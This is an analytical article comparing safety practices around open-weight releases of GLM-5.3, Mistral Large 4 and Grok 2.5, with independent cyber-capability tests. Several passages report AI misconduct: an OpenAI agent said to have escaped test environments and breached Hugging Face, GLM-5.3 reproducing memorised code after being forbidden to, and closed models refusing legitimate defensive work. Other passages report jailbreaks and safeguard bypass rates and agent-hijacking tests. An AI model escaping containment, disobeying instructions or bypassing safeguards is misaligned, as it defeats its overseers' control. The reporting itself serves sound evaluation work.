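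Mistral describes the testing differently in the two posts. In the first, it calls the testing red-teaming, which suggests a search for dangers. In the second, it describes working with security vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching", and quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen on how well the model finds flaws and at what cost. Stanciuc adds that early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral responded with two new settings. Such feedback is commercially useful to Mistral, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model could do.

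Mistral published one safety result with the weights, which is more than Zhipu is known to have published with GLM-5.3. The released model refused on average 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public collections of harmful prompts, compared with about 95% for the preview. Mistral reported that Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

With a refusal rate of 96.6%, the model failed to refuse about one request in thirty. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. More importantly, Mistral is not known to have published a refusal rate for the model after hostile retraining.

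The model is still capable once its refusals are removed. Mistral reported that the preview solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench. xAI's drafts gave 30% as an example limit on that benchmark, probably for a model with its safeguards on. If Mistral had its own limit for cyber capability, reporting this score would have been an obvious occasion to state it.

Mistral argues that this ability should be publicly available because defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and closed models refuse some of that work. It reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one test of reproducing and patching flaws because they refused the task. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but Mistral was already giving them access through its vetted partners before it published anything.

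### The releases side by side

"None found" in the table means that no such information has come to light.

| | Grok 2.5 (xAI) | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Large 4 (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | August 2025 | June 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Hosted access first | yes, since 2024 | yes, briefly | two weeks | about three weeks |
| Criterion announced | none found; older models follow newer ones | none found | none; a date, after safety work | none found; a date |
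| Tests before release | none found | none found for safety | hacking benchmarks; safety evaluation with partners, no details | cyber benchmarks, red-teaming with partners and authorities, refusals |
| Who approved it | not stated; Musk announced it | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Result that would have stopped it | none stated | none stated | none stated | none stated |
| Safety results published | none found | none found | none found | refusal rate on malicious cyber requests |
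| Licence | xAI's own, with limits on commercial use | MIT | near-MIT, with a security review for the largest hosts | Mistral's own, according to plans at the preview |

The tests that Zhipu and Mistral have described for GLM-5.3 and Large 4 all concern cyberattacks. Neither company is known to have published a result on biological or chemical weapons for these models, although xAI set its most concrete limit on help with such weapons. A model skilled at finding software flaws isn't necessarily good at laboratory work. But Zhipu justified its delay by the model's hacking ability, so the delay gives no assurance about the model's other abilities.

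### Safety practice or publicity

Zhipu's delay looks like real safety practice. The company publicly explained the delay while competing with rivals for users of open models, and it admitted that it would lose control once it released the weights. It had published GLM-5.2 without a comparable pause, so it changed its behaviour as its models became better at building attacks. The delay also gave defenders a short head start.

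Zhipu took steps to help defenders use that two-week head start. On launch day it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). More than a thousand were of critical or high severity. Zhipu also began an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix an average of nine flaws per project, but attackers can no longer use the ones they do fix.

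The launch was also an advertisement. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes Tang Jie describing the model as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense". By comparing its model with one that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general sale, and then delaying it for safety, Zhipu told customers and investors that it had reached the frontier. It needed to convince them. eWeek quoted Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, as saying that the firm was on "a completely unsustainable commercial footing".

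A pure publicity stunt doesn't seem very likely, because the publicity had drawbacks for Zhipu. Its shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the launch. Three days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page in a post warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The American government already appeared to be considering rules for open models, and a developer that calls its own model dangerous gives supporters of such rules an argument.

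The release of GLM-5.3 Flash makes it less clear that Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. Zhipu released the weights of this smaller model under the MIT licence while it was still holding back those of GLM-5.3, and no report mentions a separate safety delay for Flash. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times, according to noze. Smaller models are usually less capable, and Zhipu may have tested Flash and found it harmless. But the company is not known to have published such a finding, and the Artificial Analysis score suggests that Flash was quite able to work with security flaws. If Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, it should have explained why Flash didn't need a delay.

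Mistral's three weeks look more like ordinary product development with some safety testing included. It used the time to train the model, collect customer feedback and prepare the final version, and it advertised the model's willingness to do security work. Franzen considered the staged rollout central to how Mistral was positioning the release. The best evidence that Mistral took misuse seriously is that it gave state authorities a less restricted version, which a normal preview doesn't require. But it's hard to rely much on this evidence without knowing what those authorities found.

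For both companies, the fixed date is evidence against the stronger claims. Testing can inform a decision to publish only if some result would change the decision. Zhipu announced "two weeks" and Mistral "end of this month" before the testing was complete, and neither named a finding that would lead it to wait longer. The testing could still have improved the refusals or helped defenders prepare. A company can also set a target date and privately be willing to miss it. But outsiders have not seen either company extend a delay or cancel a release because of a bad result, so they cannot tell whether the companies were willing to stop or were only following a schedule.

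Zhipu already had what it needed to set a simple rule. It could have said that it would keep the weights closed if security partners could retrain the model to complete more than a stated number of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in six hours. It could have chosen that number using its own table, where results range from 39 for the model it had already published to 247 for the one Anthropic restricts. GLM-5.3 completed 130 before any hostile retraining. Readers might have thought the limit too high or too low, but they would have known on 28 August whether Zhipu had kept to it.

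## What independent tests found in the released models

In 2026 outside testers placed Zhipu's open models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, and found that the models attempted realistic hacking tasks without refusing. The testers included government bodies in the United States, Britain and Japan, the security firm Irregular, and SaferAI, which had earlier rated the companies' risk management. Their evaluations covered GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but not Mistral Large 4 or the Grok weights.

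### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published a month after the model's weights, CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It accessed the American models through hosted services. CAISI tested those models' capabilities without the developers' outer filters, but turned the filters back on to measure refusals.

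CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. It judged the model's overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
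|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | building attacks on known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The four models score almost the same on the science questions, so a threshold based on that test would rate them as equally capable. The other tests show clear differences between them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so developers are unlikely to have trained on the answers. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

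GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI had written, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a bad motive. Security professionals also do this kind of work, so refusing all such tasks would block legitimate uses, but an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI shows the rates in charts and doesn't state the percentages. It graded only whether and how fully a model answered, so a detailed answer counted even if it was wrong.

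In this comparison, the American models had their filters on and GLM-5.2 had none. This setup matches what users would encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

xAI's 2025 limit, fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered, called for this kind of measurement. If Zhipu had adopted a similar limit, an outside body with its own questions could have checked it within weeks of the release.

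CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked.

### How testers measure the lag behind closed models

Testers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by running them on the same tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

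*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

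The upper figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stalled.

The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate rests on only two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because they looked likely to lead the field. Most open models are further behind. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

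CAISI's estimate uses a statistical method from exam design. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Fitting this formula to many results puts all the models on one scale, even if they were tested on different tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The scale for cyber ability uses four benchmarks, so one unusual result can noticeably change a model's score.

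Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps similar indexes, differ by a few months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. For general ability, Epoch puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. CAISI had found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was further behind in general ability than in cyber. The two groups used different tests and looked at different models, so it would be unwise to base a release rule on a difference of two months.

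A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, and Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before a given ability becomes downloadable, but AISI warns that its figure for the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April.

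### GLM-5.3 and the effect of test settings

On ExploitBench, an open model caught up within months. At the start of October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, from tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open models only to a limited extent. By the end of the month it had tested GLM-5.3 and found very different results. The newer model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

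ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits attack code, and a grading tool runs it to see what it achieves. The top score of 16 means an attacker could run any program.

In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor's score. The logs showed that the model had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. The institute could not tell how much each setting had contributed.

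| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61%, best of three attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Apart from the failed run, the scores agree fairly well, and they support Zhipu's own figures. But a company that had seen only the first result could have concluded in good faith that GLM-5.3 could barely write an attack. A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the model is open, because users can keep changing the settings and tools until something works.

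With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679 in usage fees. These attacks worked on V8 alone, and the institute stresses that the results don't show a model getting past the further protections in a real browser. The flaws were public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included solutions.

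*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the firm Irregular found direct evidence of GLM-5.3 using code it remembered. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Remembered code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such memory would help much less with private software the model had never seen. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it.

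Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards directly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers think open models are unsafe, so this is weaker evidence than a government test, but it is consistent with what Irregular found. It is also relevant to Zhipu's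 two-week delay, which was supposed to harden the model before anyone could download it.

None of these tests of GLM-5.3 covers biology.

### SaferAI's findings and the Hugging Face breach

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks, which concerned knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

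SaferAI can't have had a complete score for Opus 4.7, so its estimate of the gap in cyber ability presumably relies on a partial run or on other people's figures. CAISI avoided this problem by testing ability with the filters off. SaferAI also found no refusals at all, which looks harsher than CAISI's result, but the two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks did not state a malicious purpose.

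TechCrunch first reported the findings, and Zhipu did not answer its questions about them. The main reply came from defenders of open models, who pointed to the breach at Hugging Face, which had turned to GLM-5.2 after leading American models declined to help. The OpenAI agent behind the breach was one of several that had escaped from test environments around that time, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article.

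The American models' refusals came from the same kind of caution that made Opus 4.7 look safe in SaferAI's test. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the intruder's code and ask what it does, and a filter can misclassify this as a request from the intruder. A developer can solve the problem by vetting defenders and giving them a less restricted model, but a victim who wasn't vetted beforehand may have to wait while the attack continues.

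Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He said that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, much faster than a hospital can change its defences, and that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

Both have a point, but neither has measured whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The breach is only one case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models, but it does show a real benefit of GLM-5.2. Testers were worried about GLM-5.3 because it was much better at building attacks, and the Hugging Face case doesn't show that defenders needed that skill in a downloadable model.

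Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 is also useful for routine defence. The security firm Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user open another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

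### Tests of Mistral and Grok models

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 only at the end of October 2026, after most of these tests. xAI's Grok 2.5 has been available for more than a year, but it was already an old model when it came out. AISI and CAISI have focused on the open models they consider most capable.

Outside researchers have tested newer Grok models that xAI hosts. Xingjun Ma and colleagues (2026) included one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, in a safety report on six models. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that each defeated Grok 4.5's safeguards across many kinds of request, and that it found the same weakness in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results don't show how the Grok 2.5 weights would perform in the same tests, because Grok 2.5 is a different model and its weights run without xAI's filters.

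### From a score to a threshold

Capability scores don't measure how much harm a model would do, which also depends on who uses it, what they attack, how well the target defends itself, and what they could have done without the model. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. However, AISI didn't tune the open models to get the most out of them, and CAISI didn't remove their refusals. Both choices make the models look less dangerous.

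A threshold has to state which test results the company would treat as too dangerous. Meta's two examples of a "high" cyber risk show how this could work. The first is an undetected break-in to a whole company network. GLM-5.2 would probably not have met it, because it stalled about a third of the way through AISI's test network. GLM-5.3 comes closer to the second, a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. On seven ExploitBench tasks, it wrote attacks that could run any code within V8. Meta's staff might have decided that these attacks didn't count, because the flaws were already known and the test left out the rest of the browser, but they would have had to justify that decision.

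The threshold also has to specify how the model is tested. Suppose Zhipu had promised to withhold any model that scored above 55% on ExploitBench. It could have released GLM-5.3 based on its own figure of 54.4%, but not based on CAISI's 61%. The two figures may differ only because CAISI counted the best of three attempts. Counting the best attempt is more sensible for an open release, since anyone with the weights can try as often as they like.

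Zhipu has published no limit on how capable an open model may be, so it would have broken no such promise by releasing GLM-5.3, whatever the model scored.
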